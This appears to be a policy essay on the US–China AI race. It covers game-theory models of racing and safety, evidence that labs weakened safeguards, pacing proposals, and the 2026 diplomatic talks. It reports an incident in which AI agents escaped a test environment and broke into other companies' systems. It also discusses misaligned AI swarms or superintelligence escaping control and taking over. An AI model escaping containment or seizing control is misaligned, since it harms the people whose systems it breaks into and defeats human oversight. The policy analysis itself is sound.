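Sacks's positions are consistent if winning means selling the most technology, since he opposes both export limits and safety rules that could lose American companies customers. They are much harder to reconcile with his warning that "every month counts" in a lead of six to nine months. Someone who took that warning literally would worry far more about selling China a million H200s than about requiring companies to publish safety reports. Sacks may sincerely believe that sales protect the lead in the long run, but Huawei's chip shortage and Beijing's import limits make that claim hard to believe for now.

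Readers can therefore reasonably give less weight to warnings about China from people who want to sell it chips. This criticism doesn't apply to someone who would ban the sales and also reject safety rules, and it has applied less to the administration since November, when it closed the rental loophole.

The inconsistency also doesn't show that any particular safety rule is justified. A bad rule would add to whatever lead the US lost through a bad decision about chips. If chip sales cut the American lead to three months, a 30-day review that held up development would use up a third of what was left.

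## Does racing make a catastrophe more likely?

Racing probably makes a catastrophe more likely, because competitors can move faster by skipping precautions. The size of the effect depends on how long those precautions take and how hard advanced AI is to control, and nobody knows either. However, in the best-known model of an AI race, a longer lead makes the leader more careful, which supports the race argument's case for keeping America well ahead of China.

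### A race between two teams

That model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that became a journal article in 2016. In it, several teams race to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

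The winning team's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing one.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If enmity is 1, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster, and if it is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins.

In the simplest case there are two teams, and each knows the other's capability. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses a safety level of *s*. The follower has to compare two options:

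1. To overtake the leader, it must cut its own safety level to just below *s* − Δ. Winning is then worth about *s* − Δ to it, because that is its chance of success.
2. If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower.

Overtaking pays if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader can work this out too. It takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the follower to overtake, so its safety level is

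*s* = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2, and the race ends in disaster 80 percent of the time. If enmity is only 0.4, the leader's safety level rises to 0.5. The follower would have to cut its own safety level to 0.3 to win, and winning would be worth 0.3 to it. The leader's victory is already worth the same to the follower (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3), so the follower has nothing to gain.

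### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also modeled races with more teams, and races in which teams know less about each other. They assumed that each team's capability is random, up to some maximum. The table shows results from their formulas for full enmity and a maximum capability of 2.

| Chance of disaster | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability, even its own | 0% | 60% |
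| Each team knows only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Every team knows everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. When capabilities are public, a larger field tends to leave the best team with a smaller lead. When no team knows its own capability or anyone else's, each of five equally careful teams has only a one in five chance of winning, so it has less to lose by cutting corners on safety. The exception is when teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more to winning than cutting corners does. A larger field then makes it more likely that the winner is capable enough to take precautions and still win.

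The researchers were surprised to find that having no information is always at least as safe as the other two cases. A leader that knows its rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead, while a team with no information can't react to how close its rival is.

The finding that knowing a rival's progress makes a race more dangerous would be a strange basis for policy, since it suggests that governments should stop measuring how far behind China is. It also depends on each team choosing its safety level only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any time and finds the opposite. In its model, firms that can see each other's progress can restrain themselves, because each knows that the other will respond if it speeds up. A firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes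 restraint harder to maintain.

The second model is closer to the real situation, because AI developers and governments make many decisions over several years. But Armstrong and colleagues' result could still apply near the end of a race, when there is no time left to respond.

### Does a lead buy safety?

In the two-team model, doubling the lead has the same effect on safety as halving enmity. The model therefore supports the case for both tighter chip controls to stay ahead and better relations with Beijing.

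These policies can work against each other. If export controls raised the American lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raised enmity between the two countries from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.5 to about 0.38.

In this model, enmity measures how bad losing the race is compared with disaster, so it also falls when a government becomes more afraid of disaster, even if it doesn't like its rival any better. Persuading officials in both governments that AI could kill everyone would make the race safer in the same way as improving relations would.

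Leads in the model can be converted to months because a lead of 1 equals the whole advantage a team would gain by dropping every precaution. If complete safety took 30 months longer than no safety, a six-month lead would be 0.2. If it took only six months longer, the same lead would be 1, which is enough for complete safety even at full enmity.

Scott Alexander's figures create a difficulty for critics of racing. They suggest that the safety rules now in force delay companies by a few days at most. If so, competition should put little pressure on companies to skip those precautions. The danger from racing comes mainly from the pressure to skip precautions that take months, such as waiting until researchers understand a new model before using it to build the next one. Taking those slower precautions could also use up America's lead.

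Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 for a long American lead. He wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver," because America could spend part of it on extra safety work at the most dangerous moment and then use its strength to set up an international safety regime.

Rendall and colleagues object that this plan assumes too much. China would have to let America reach superintelligence without attacking first, then either give in to pressure or have its government overthrown without unacceptable harm. An American monopoly could also help someone become a dictator at home. The American government would also have to want to use its lead to work on safety. They say the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned, although its 2025 action plan supported research on controlling AI.

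The last objection is the most damaging to the race argument. In the model, the leader automatically uses its lead for safety because it has no other use for it, but a real government has to decide to accept a delay, and each delay will seem to help China. Someone who says that America needs a lead so that it can be careful should welcome some rules that delay it by a month. David Sacks, who says that "every month counts," can rely on the lead for safety only if he is willing to give up some months later.

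One country's lead may also fail to stop the other from racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause or race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe from racing. When the two are nearly level and fear losing the race more than they fear catastrophe, both race. When one is well ahead, it may find it safer to pause, while the other sees a chance to catch up and races. Both pause if they fear catastrophe enough.

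Supporters of the race argument fear exactly this combination of a paused leader and a reckless follower. The model shows that it could arise between rational governments, but not how likely it is. The researchers chose the 15 percent figure themselves, based on surveys. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence.

### Being overtaken

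Three papers apply this kind of reasoning to the United States and China. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) mostly accept the assumptions of people who want to race but argue that racing is still a mistake. Rendall wrote the third with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum.

The most ordinary danger of racing is that America might lose. Rendall and colleagues point out that at most one country can win, and that nothing guarantees it will be the United States. If China isn't yet racing to build superintelligence, seeing America race could persuade it to start.

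America could also do most of the work and then lose its lead to theft. Katzke and Futerman note that even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say most experts put AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 can withstand the best-equipped foreign governments. They doubt that any quick fix could get a company to level 4 or 5 within a few months.

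Supporters of racing can reply that a country is more likely to lose a race it doesn't enter. That is a good answer if China will race anyway. But the theft problem is a reason for stronger security, even if it slows development somewhat.

### War

Katzke and Futerman start from the belief that the first country with superintelligence could disarm everyone else. China would then have good reason to stop an American project before it finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centers. They see three ways to avoid this danger, and think each one defeats the purpose of racing:

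- China doesn't realize how important superintelligence is. But then China isn't racing, and America has no need to hurry.
- America keeps its progress secret. That would be very hard, since a large project uses conspicuous amounts of electricity, equipment and skilled labor.
- China thinks it can win, so it has no reason to attack. But then the race is close, and America has no time to spare for safety.

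Spying creates a related problem. If China can steal the results, America's lead disappears. If it can't, China has more reason to attack.

AI could make nuclear war more likely even if nobody attacks a data center. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that AI may help militaries find an enemy's missiles and submarines. A country that fears losing its nuclear weapons in a first strike has to react faster to ambiguous warnings. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so both sides could enter a crisis expecting to win. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, whose status the United States and China already dispute.

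Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that China or America would start a war over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over seemingly harmless computer research. But leaders might be more willing to attack if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government facing permanent defeat might do so again.

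The risk of war is a particular problem for Aschenbrenner's plan. A long American lead would give developers more time to be careful, but China would also have more reason to fear it. Even an extremely careful American project could provoke an attack if Beijing expected the United States to use the finished system against it.

### Losing control

The third danger is that the AI escapes human control and nobody wins. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two main reasons why racing makes this more likely.

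Much safety research is useful only if a developer can stop. Researchers test models for dangerous abilities and hidden goals so that people can hold back a model that fails. A developer gains little from running these tests if it will go ahead whatever the results.

Racing also leaves less time to learn from each generation of models. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation before a more capable one replaces it. When models reach a given level of capability, researchers therefore know less about safety than they otherwise would.

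Supporters of fast development answer that safety research needs better AI more than anything else. They argue that researchers can't easily predict how a superhuman system will behave by studying weak ones, and that advanced models could do some of the research themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that stronger models may help, but point out that a slower developer would have more time to use the same models. They also note that AI can't do much to speed up elections, legislation or treaties.

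Marc Andreessen rejects the whole concern because he thinks extinction risk is imaginary. The political scientist James Fearon makes a more careful objection, asking how anyone can usefully define superintelligence if it is assumed to be something people can't yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues, who quote Fearon, reply that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger.

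The reply shows that an unfamiliar danger can be real, but not that this one is likely. Estimates of its likelihood come mostly from surveys. Roussel and colleagues report that AI researchers' median forecast for human extinction is often around 5 percent, and that between 38 and 51 percent of researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. These are opinions about something that has never happened, and they could be badly wrong in either direction, but they make it hard to defend treating the risk as zero.

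In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms race when the chance of disaster is low and restrain themselves when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, they might do either, depending on what each expects the other to do. The firms consider only the profits they would lose in a disaster, so they may race at a level of risk that everyone else would find unacceptable.

Some of the other dangers would remain even if AI always obeyed its operators. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways AI could cause a catastrophe, and only the first involves AI with the wrong goals seizing power. The others are a malevolent group using obedient AI to dominate the world, a preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual, unintended transfer of power to machines.

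### Is decisive AI also dangerous AI?

Katzke and Futerman argue that racing is extremely dangerous under the same assumption that makes it seem necessary, which is that the first superintelligence will be powerful enough to defeat any army. If that is true, losing control of it would threaten the country that built it as much as its enemies.

This part of the claim is convincing, because a system that could overcome China's defenses could probably overcome America's too. But a decisive advantage might come from many separate inventions, such as better missile defenses and cheaper drones, with people in charge of each. Losing control of one would then be much less serious. Katzke and Futerman expect the system to act autonomously, since autonomy is an important part of its military value.

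They also argue that racing makes loss of control more likely. Only a sudden jump in capability could give one country a decisive advantage, because gradual improvement would leave other countries time to catch up or intervene. A sudden jump would also leave developers the least time to adapt their methods of control.

This second step is weaker because it shows only that control would be harder than in a slow transition. If control turns out to be easy, a fast transition could still be fairly safe. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes the difficulty of control as the main disagreement between people who expect the winner to dominate the world and people who expect extinction. According to the paper, both groups expect AI to improve very quickly, but those who fear domination assume that its operators will stay in control, while those who fear extinction think that nobody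 is on track to learn how to control it.

The claim refutes one common form of the race argument, in which AI is powerful enough for China to conquer the world with it but not powerful enough to need much caution. Whether racing is worth the risk still depends on how bad domination would be compared with extinction and on how much racing changes the chance of each. The claim doesn't apply to Sacks's view of winning as selling the most chips and models, since that kind of race doesn't require AI that could defeat an army.

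Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be decisive, even with very powerful AI. An army whose AI was 15 generations ahead of its enemy's might be unbeatable, but a lead of one generation might give it only a modest advantage. They acknowledge that AI improving itself could open up a huge gap, but think the leader is also most likely to lose control of its AI during rapid self-improvement, and so lose its advantage.

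### What if a less careful rival wins?

Dario Amodei and others worry that if America slows down, a less careful country will build superintelligence first. Katzke and Futerman take this worry seriously and give an example. Suppose the US government thinks that if it builds a superintelligence, there is a 10 percent chance it will lose control of the system. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one and either lose control of it or use it to dominate America. If the US government considered loss of control and Chinese domination equally bad, it would build the system, despite the danger to humanity.

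The example is fair to supporters of racing, but it makes racing look somewhat too good. An American superintelligence wouldn't necessarily stop China from building its own and losing control of it, so the risk after an American victory could be more than 10 percent. An agreement that both sides could check might also reduce the 20 percent to below 10, and America would then do better to hold back.

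*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar trap. If a catastrophe would hurt both countries equally whoever caused it, the harm does not affect a country's choice between going first and letting its rival do so. Both countries may then rush ahead even when they expect the result to be worse than nothing, a situation the paper calls the "suicide region." The trap disappears if whoever deploys the system has to pay for enough of the total harm, although it is hard to see who could collect damages from a superpower.

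Much depends on how good it would be for both sides to hold back. The table lists the values the papers assign to each outcome. These values can be compared only within a row.

| Value to a state | Both hold back | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present it | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Their values after adding the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
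| Their values after also doubting that a lead is decisive | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant choice in the third row, which is true only if "dominant" means strictly better whatever the rival does. A state in that row loses nothing by racing if its rival holds back, and gains if its rival races, so a government with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race.

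Their conclusion therefore also depends on the claim that holding back makes the rival less likely to race. They say that racing frightens the other side and convinces it that restraint is hopeless. Using the numbers in the third row, holding back is the better choice only if it cuts the rival's chance of racing by more than a third, for example from 60 percent to below 40. However, they meant the numbers only to rank the outcomes and warn against relying on the exact values.

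Katzke and Futerman's row is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does, and races only out of fear that the other will race. With their numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. They get this result by assuming that winning a race alone is barely better than both sides racing, because the winner still risks war, loss of control and dictatorship.

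The race argument is much stronger under the values Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign to the possible outcomes than under Katzke and Futerman's. Someone who expects a safe American victory to be nearly as good as mutual restraint would need strong evidence that China would hold back before favoring restraint, whereas someone who thinks that victory would probably be a disaster would need very little. None of the papers shows that a country should hold back if its rival is certain to race, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explicitly take no position on that.

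### The race among American companies

American companies would be racing each other even if China had no AI industry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the effect of this competition with a model of three labs. The model covers the period between AI that can automate the engineering of new models and AI that is better than human scientists in every field. Each lab gains customers by arriving first, but bears only part of the risk its speed creates for everyone.

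In the main scenario, racing labs get through this period in 18 months and have a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If one rule set the pace for all three labs in their joint interest, they would take 69 months and the risk would be about 4 percent. Requiring every lab to use 25 percent of its compute for safety, up from 5 percent, would reduce the risk only to 54 percent, because the labs would still be racing.

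These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then set the strength of competition so that the labs would choose that speed, so the model can't show that real competition is that strong. It is more useful for comparing policies, and suggests that one careful lab achieves much less than a rule that binds all of them. Gan expects the six companies' White House accord of September 2026 to do little to slow them, since it doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

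A binding American law could reduce the pressure that American companies put on each other, even if China ignored the law. They would still face pressure from Chinese companies, but a law that delayed them by a few days would add little to that pressure.

### Have companies cut corners?

Evidence from real companies is weaker than the theory, partly because outsiders rarely know why a company changed a safety policy. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026), an article on a small AI news site, reports that Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 under competitive pressure. That policy sets out the safeguards the company promises to apply as its models become more dangerous. If the article is right about the motive, the case is striking because Anthropic has supported more safety regulation than its main rivals.

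An older example comes from OpenAI, which in 2023 promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of superintelligence. It disbanded the team in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that it never delivered the promised compute. The team would have had to compete for that compute with projects that brought in customers, but the report doesn't prove that competition was the reason.

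Safeguards may be weakest on models the public can't see. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning said there had been many cases of companies not deploying safeguards on the models they use internally. This matters because companies use those models to build the next generation. Haste could explain the missing safeguards, but so could cost or researchers' wish to work with unrestricted models.

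Mills (2026) reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that industry insiders told Axios the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety. Insiders are well placed to feel the pressure to race. But companies also benefit from the idea that none of them can risk slowing down alone, since it excuses whatever they do.

Some companies have slowed down despite the pressure to race. Voss reports that OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement learning run in August 2026, after cybersecurity researchers gave its GPT-6 Astra model a "Critical" rating under the company's own safety framework. The pause cut off some business customers in the middle of their work.

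At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its newest model by at least six weeks to make sure it met safety standards, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). The company also began a trial in which it waits 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research that would make future models more capable. Amodei wants regulators to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

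Six weeks is about 16 to 23 percent of a lead of six to nine months, so Anthropic gave up much more time than it loses to SB 53. Its decision shows that competition doesn't make every company take every shortcut. But one company's delay doesn't stop its rivals, and Anthropic's trial is much shorter than the wait Amodei thinks everyone should have to accept.

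## Could the United States slow down without losing its lead?

The United States could probably delay its AI development by several months and stay ahead of China. If Chinese developers depend heavily on American models, the delay could be longer, though probably less than a year. A longer delay would preserve the lead only if China slowed down too. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to discuss AI risks and to open a channel for reporting incidents, but neither has accepted a limit on what its companies may build.

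Proposals for pacing, which means deliberately slowing or timing the development of more capable models, differ mainly in how they treat China. The United States could slow down regardless of what China does, slow down only while it stays ahead, or slow down together with China under an agreement that lets each side check the other's compliance.

### Slowing down alone

Under the best-known proposals of 2026, the United States would not slow down indefinitely on its own. If it halted development with a lead of six to nine months and Chinese developers kept up their usual speed, China would catch up in about that time. After that, the danger from the most advanced models would depend largely on how careful Chinese companies were.

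Anthropic called in June for a way to pause AI development around the world. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the proposed pause would require leading labs in several countries to stop at the same time, with effective checks. Both the United States and China would therefore have to take part. In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

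### Spending part of the lead

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a more detailed plan, from a group known for its AI forecasts. It would have America slow down while it is ahead and speed up again if China were about to overtake it. The group describes four possible rules:

1. Companies spend all their compute running existing models for customers. They keep earning money but can't train anything new. The group sees this as a stopgap.
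2. Companies spend at least 70 percent of their compute on customers and 25 percent on safety research, which leaves 5 percent for making models more capable. They have to publish the safety research, so a company that used this compute to improve its models would be giving the improvements to its competitors.
3. Companies may use only older models to help with AI research, perhaps ones that finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule has the most effect when AI is speeding up research the most.
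4. Outside assessors estimate how much risk each company is creating, and the government sets a limit, such as a 1 percent chance of an existential catastrophe per month.

Auditors with extensive access to each company would enforce the rules. The group considers the risk limit the best of the four if the government runs it well, because it rewards companies for choosing safer methods as well as for slowing down. But it is also the easiest to abuse, because a hostile official could pressure the assessors to punish one company, whereas a rule about compute applies to every company equally.

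The group acknowledges that a limit of 1 percent a month is very loose. In its example, AI has a 75 percent chance of irreversibly taking control if companies go at full speed, and the United States could reduce that to around 40 percent while staying ahead of China. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that even supporters of this plan don't expect it to make AI safe.

### Would a slower America slow China?

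The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped improving their models. It reasons that much of China's progress comes from training on the answers of American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. A halt would leave Chinese companies with fewer new advances to learn from or steal.

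A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let *L* be the lead in months, *d* the share of China's progress that depends on America's, and *u* the speed at which America continues, as a fraction of its normal speed. China then moves at a speed of 1 − *d* + *du*, and catches up after

*L* / ((1 − *d*)(1 − *u*)) months

The table shows the results for a six-month lead.

| Share of China's progress that depends on America's | Time to catch up if the US halts | Time to catch up if the US goes at half speed |
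|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 12 months |
| A quarter | 8 months | 16 months |
| Half | 12 months | 24 months |

To make a lead of four to eight months last a year, the United States would have to develop AI at between one third and two thirds of its normal speed. At half speed, the lead would last twice as long as it would under a complete halt, but American development would be delayed by the same total amount.

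The evidence for so much dependence is mixed. Distillation has probably helped, but Kimi K3 came out too soon after Fable 5 to owe most of its abilities to that model, and Chinese labs have developed efficient methods of their own. Anthropic, which has complained strongly about distillation, also says that Chinese labs have "world-class talent" and are held back by a shortage of compute. An American slowdown would not reduce China's supply of chips.

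Any effect of a halt on China would also take time to appear, because Chinese companies could keep learning from the American models that already exist. Nobody has measured how much they rely on those models, so a cautious government would assume that a halt uses up a six-month lead in six to eight months. It would end the halt well before then to keep some of the lead.

The group's argument about theft is stronger. If American companies race to build superhuman AI before fixing their weak security, China might steal it almost immediately. If they slowed down and used the time to improve their security, they could have a larger lead when it mattered most.

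The plan also depends on America noticing in time that China is catching up. Public releases would reveal some of China's progress, but a Chinese company or the military could keep its best model secret. American officials would then either end the slowdown too early, out of caution, or discover too late that the country had lost its lead.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

An agreement with China could last much longer, as long as neither side gained by cheating. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, examines when that would be true. In its model, two countries each choose between careful and accelerated development, and exactly one of them builds AGI first.

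The winner receives a benefit, *A*, and the other country receives a smaller benefit, *B*, from adopting the technology later. If both countries choose the same speed, each has an even chance of winning. A careful country that faces an accelerating rival has a lower chance, *x*. If either country accelerates, the added risk of catastrophe reduces the benefit to each by *c*.

Suppose, only for illustration, that *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is one in four. The table gives the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

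| Choices | Payoffs if the added risk costs each side 1 | Payoffs if it costs each side 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| US careful, China accelerates | 3, 7 | 1, 5 |
| US accelerates, China careful | 7, 3 | 5, 1 |
| Both accelerate | 5, 5 | 3, 3 |

When the cost is 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If China is careful, America gets 7 by accelerating and only 6 by being careful. If China accelerates, America gets 5 by accelerating and only 3 by being careful. America therefore accelerates either way, and so does China. Both end up with 5, although each would have got 6 if both had been careful.

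When the cost is 3, the two countries are in an assurance game, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. If China is careful, America now gets 6 by being careful too and 5 by accelerating. But if America expects China to accelerate, it should still accelerate, because it would get 3 that way and only 1 by being careful.

What separates the two games is whether *c* is larger than (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), the expected gain from accelerating against a careful rival. In this example the gain is 2. If America thinks China will be careful with probability *q*, being careful is the better choice when

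*q* × *c* > (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)

If the cost is 3, America needs to be more than two-thirds sure that China would be careful. If the cost is 10, a chance of just over one in five is enough. If the cost is 1, even certainty isn't enough.

Inspections can raise *q*, but they don't help much if a government thinks *c* is tiny. The model assumes that both governments agree about the danger, which Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation. A president who considers extinction risk a hoax would see a prisoner's dilemma even if his Chinese counterpart saw an assurance game.

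A country also has little reason to race for its own AGI if it expects to do nearly as well by adopting someone else's. The RAND researchers note that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models. If so, China might accept a limit on frontier development more readily than the United States would.

They also model a race with many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any of them. Each country can punish cheating by accelerating in later rounds. This threat deters cheating well while AGI is probably many rounds away, but poorly if the next round could be the last, so an agreement should be easier to sustain if the countries make it early. A RAND follow-up by Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds risks that build up over time and finds that these risks could make cooperation possible.

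### What each side would have to verify

A promise to slow down is hard to check because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one. The AI Futures Project proposes similar rules for an international agreement as for a domestic one, but with much tougher checks. Each country would need to know:

- where the other's AI chips are, including any in secret data centers
- how much of that compute is going into new models, and how much into serving customers
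- how capable the other's unreleased models are
- which models its companies are using to do AI research

Under a domestic rule, auditors inside American companies could check most of this. A government could do much more than a company to deceive auditors, for example by tampering with equipment in its own data centers. The group therefore wants hardware that inspectors can trust, such as devices that monitor the traffic between chips. It also suggests modifying data centers so that they can run models but not train them.

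Much of this technology isn't ready. If the two countries had to stop suddenly, the group thinks each might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a while. Inspections could also reveal American companies' algorithms and expose Chinese companies that used smuggled Nvidia chips.

A long agreement is also dangerous because both countries would probably keep adding chips that they couldn't use to train better models. If the agreement then collapsed, they could put all of that compute into a burst of development. Still, the group thinks the world could gain years or even decades through an international agreement, while the United States could gain at most about a year by acting alone.

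### The industry asks for a slowdown

In late July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. Soon afterwards, employees of the leading AI companies published a petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

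The petition asked for the ability to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown, because each company and country was under pressure not to do so alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that OpenAI helped with the wording and that Altman had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

On September 12 Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the OpenAI incident had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet.

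Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

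Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and that coordinated pacing could provide this time without giving up America's lead. The AI Futures Project thinks America can gain less time than that on its own. By that estimate, Amodei would need China's cooperation or a larger lead than America has now, which he hopes to get through tighter chip controls.

Musk and Altman publicly agreed with him. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that within nine hours the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already supported having the ability to slow down, according to a comment that a Google researcher attached to the July petition.

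Critics questioned the executives' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, and doubted that the industry should police itself. A rule that kept every company in its current position could benefit the leader. But Altman and Musk, whose companies were behind Anthropic, also supported the idea, which is harder to explain as self-interest.

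### Trump and Beijing reject the idea

Trump answered on September 13 during a trip to Ireland. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters, adding that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way. The Associated Press reports that he accepted there could be guardrails but blamed "negative forces" for warning about things that wouldn't happen. The next day he wrote that the only guardrail America needed was a strong and smart president.

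David Sacks told the executives that they could slow down without the government's help, by agreeing not to build superintelligence, according to the Associated Press. He had a point, since any company can delay its own models, as Anthropic later did. But one company can't make its competitors wait, and an agreement among all of them might break antitrust law, so the companies have a reason to want the government involved.

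In his UN speech on September 22, Trump rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He said the United States would lead responsibly and watch AI closely through its Department of Justice. Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026) reports that the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries had just called for binding safety measures. Neither the United States nor China supported them.

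China's government was no more enthusiastic about Amodei's plan. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, called the American debate "fear-mongering" that would hinder sound global AI governance. According to *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026), many in China saw the proposed slowdown as another attempt, like the chip controls, to preserve America's lead. Boris Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, described it as an effort "to hang on to a vanishing market lead."

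Amodei's proposal gave grounds for suspicion. He wanted China to accept a speed limit while the United States continued to deny it advanced chips. If both countries slowed down equally, China would stay behind and have fewer chips to catch up with later. Beijing would probably want something in return, most obviously access to chips.

### What the two governments agreed

Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) is the American record of the visit, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes it alongside the Chinese State Council's statement. The two texts contain the same commitments in almost the same words:

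- a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits," with the next meeting due in November
- a channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents

The most visible difference is that the American text uses Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence," where the Chinese text uses "AI." Neither text commits either country to limit its models or compute, or to allow inspections. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) describes the summit as producing few breakthroughs, though Xi said that AI must develop under human control.

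The incident channel could still be useful. If an AI system escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. Amodei welcomed the channel, though he had wanted much more.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control," according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

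### Would Beijing ever accept limits?

The events of 2026 don't justify the assumption, made by some supporters of the race argument, that China would never accept limits on AI. Beijing agreed to an incident channel and a dialogue about AI risks, and Xi has repeatedly endorsed human control. Paul Triolo, an analyst at the advisory firm DGA, told Forlini that Xi wanted a "serious dialogue on frontier AI model safety."

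But China has given up very little in the talks so far. A government can exchange views and promise human control without delaying any models, and a skeptic can reasonably say that this is why Beijing is willing to talk. Triolo also said that any agreement was a long way off, because the two countries had not settled basic questions such as which models to test and how.

China rejected Amodei's plan, but it might respond differently to an offer from the US government that treated both sides more equally. Amodei's plan came from the head of an American company, had been denounced by the US president, and would have left China behind and short of chips. Washington has not publicly made a more equal offer. American officials use China as an excuse not to slow down, and Trump's refusal to slow down gives Chinese officials the same excuse.

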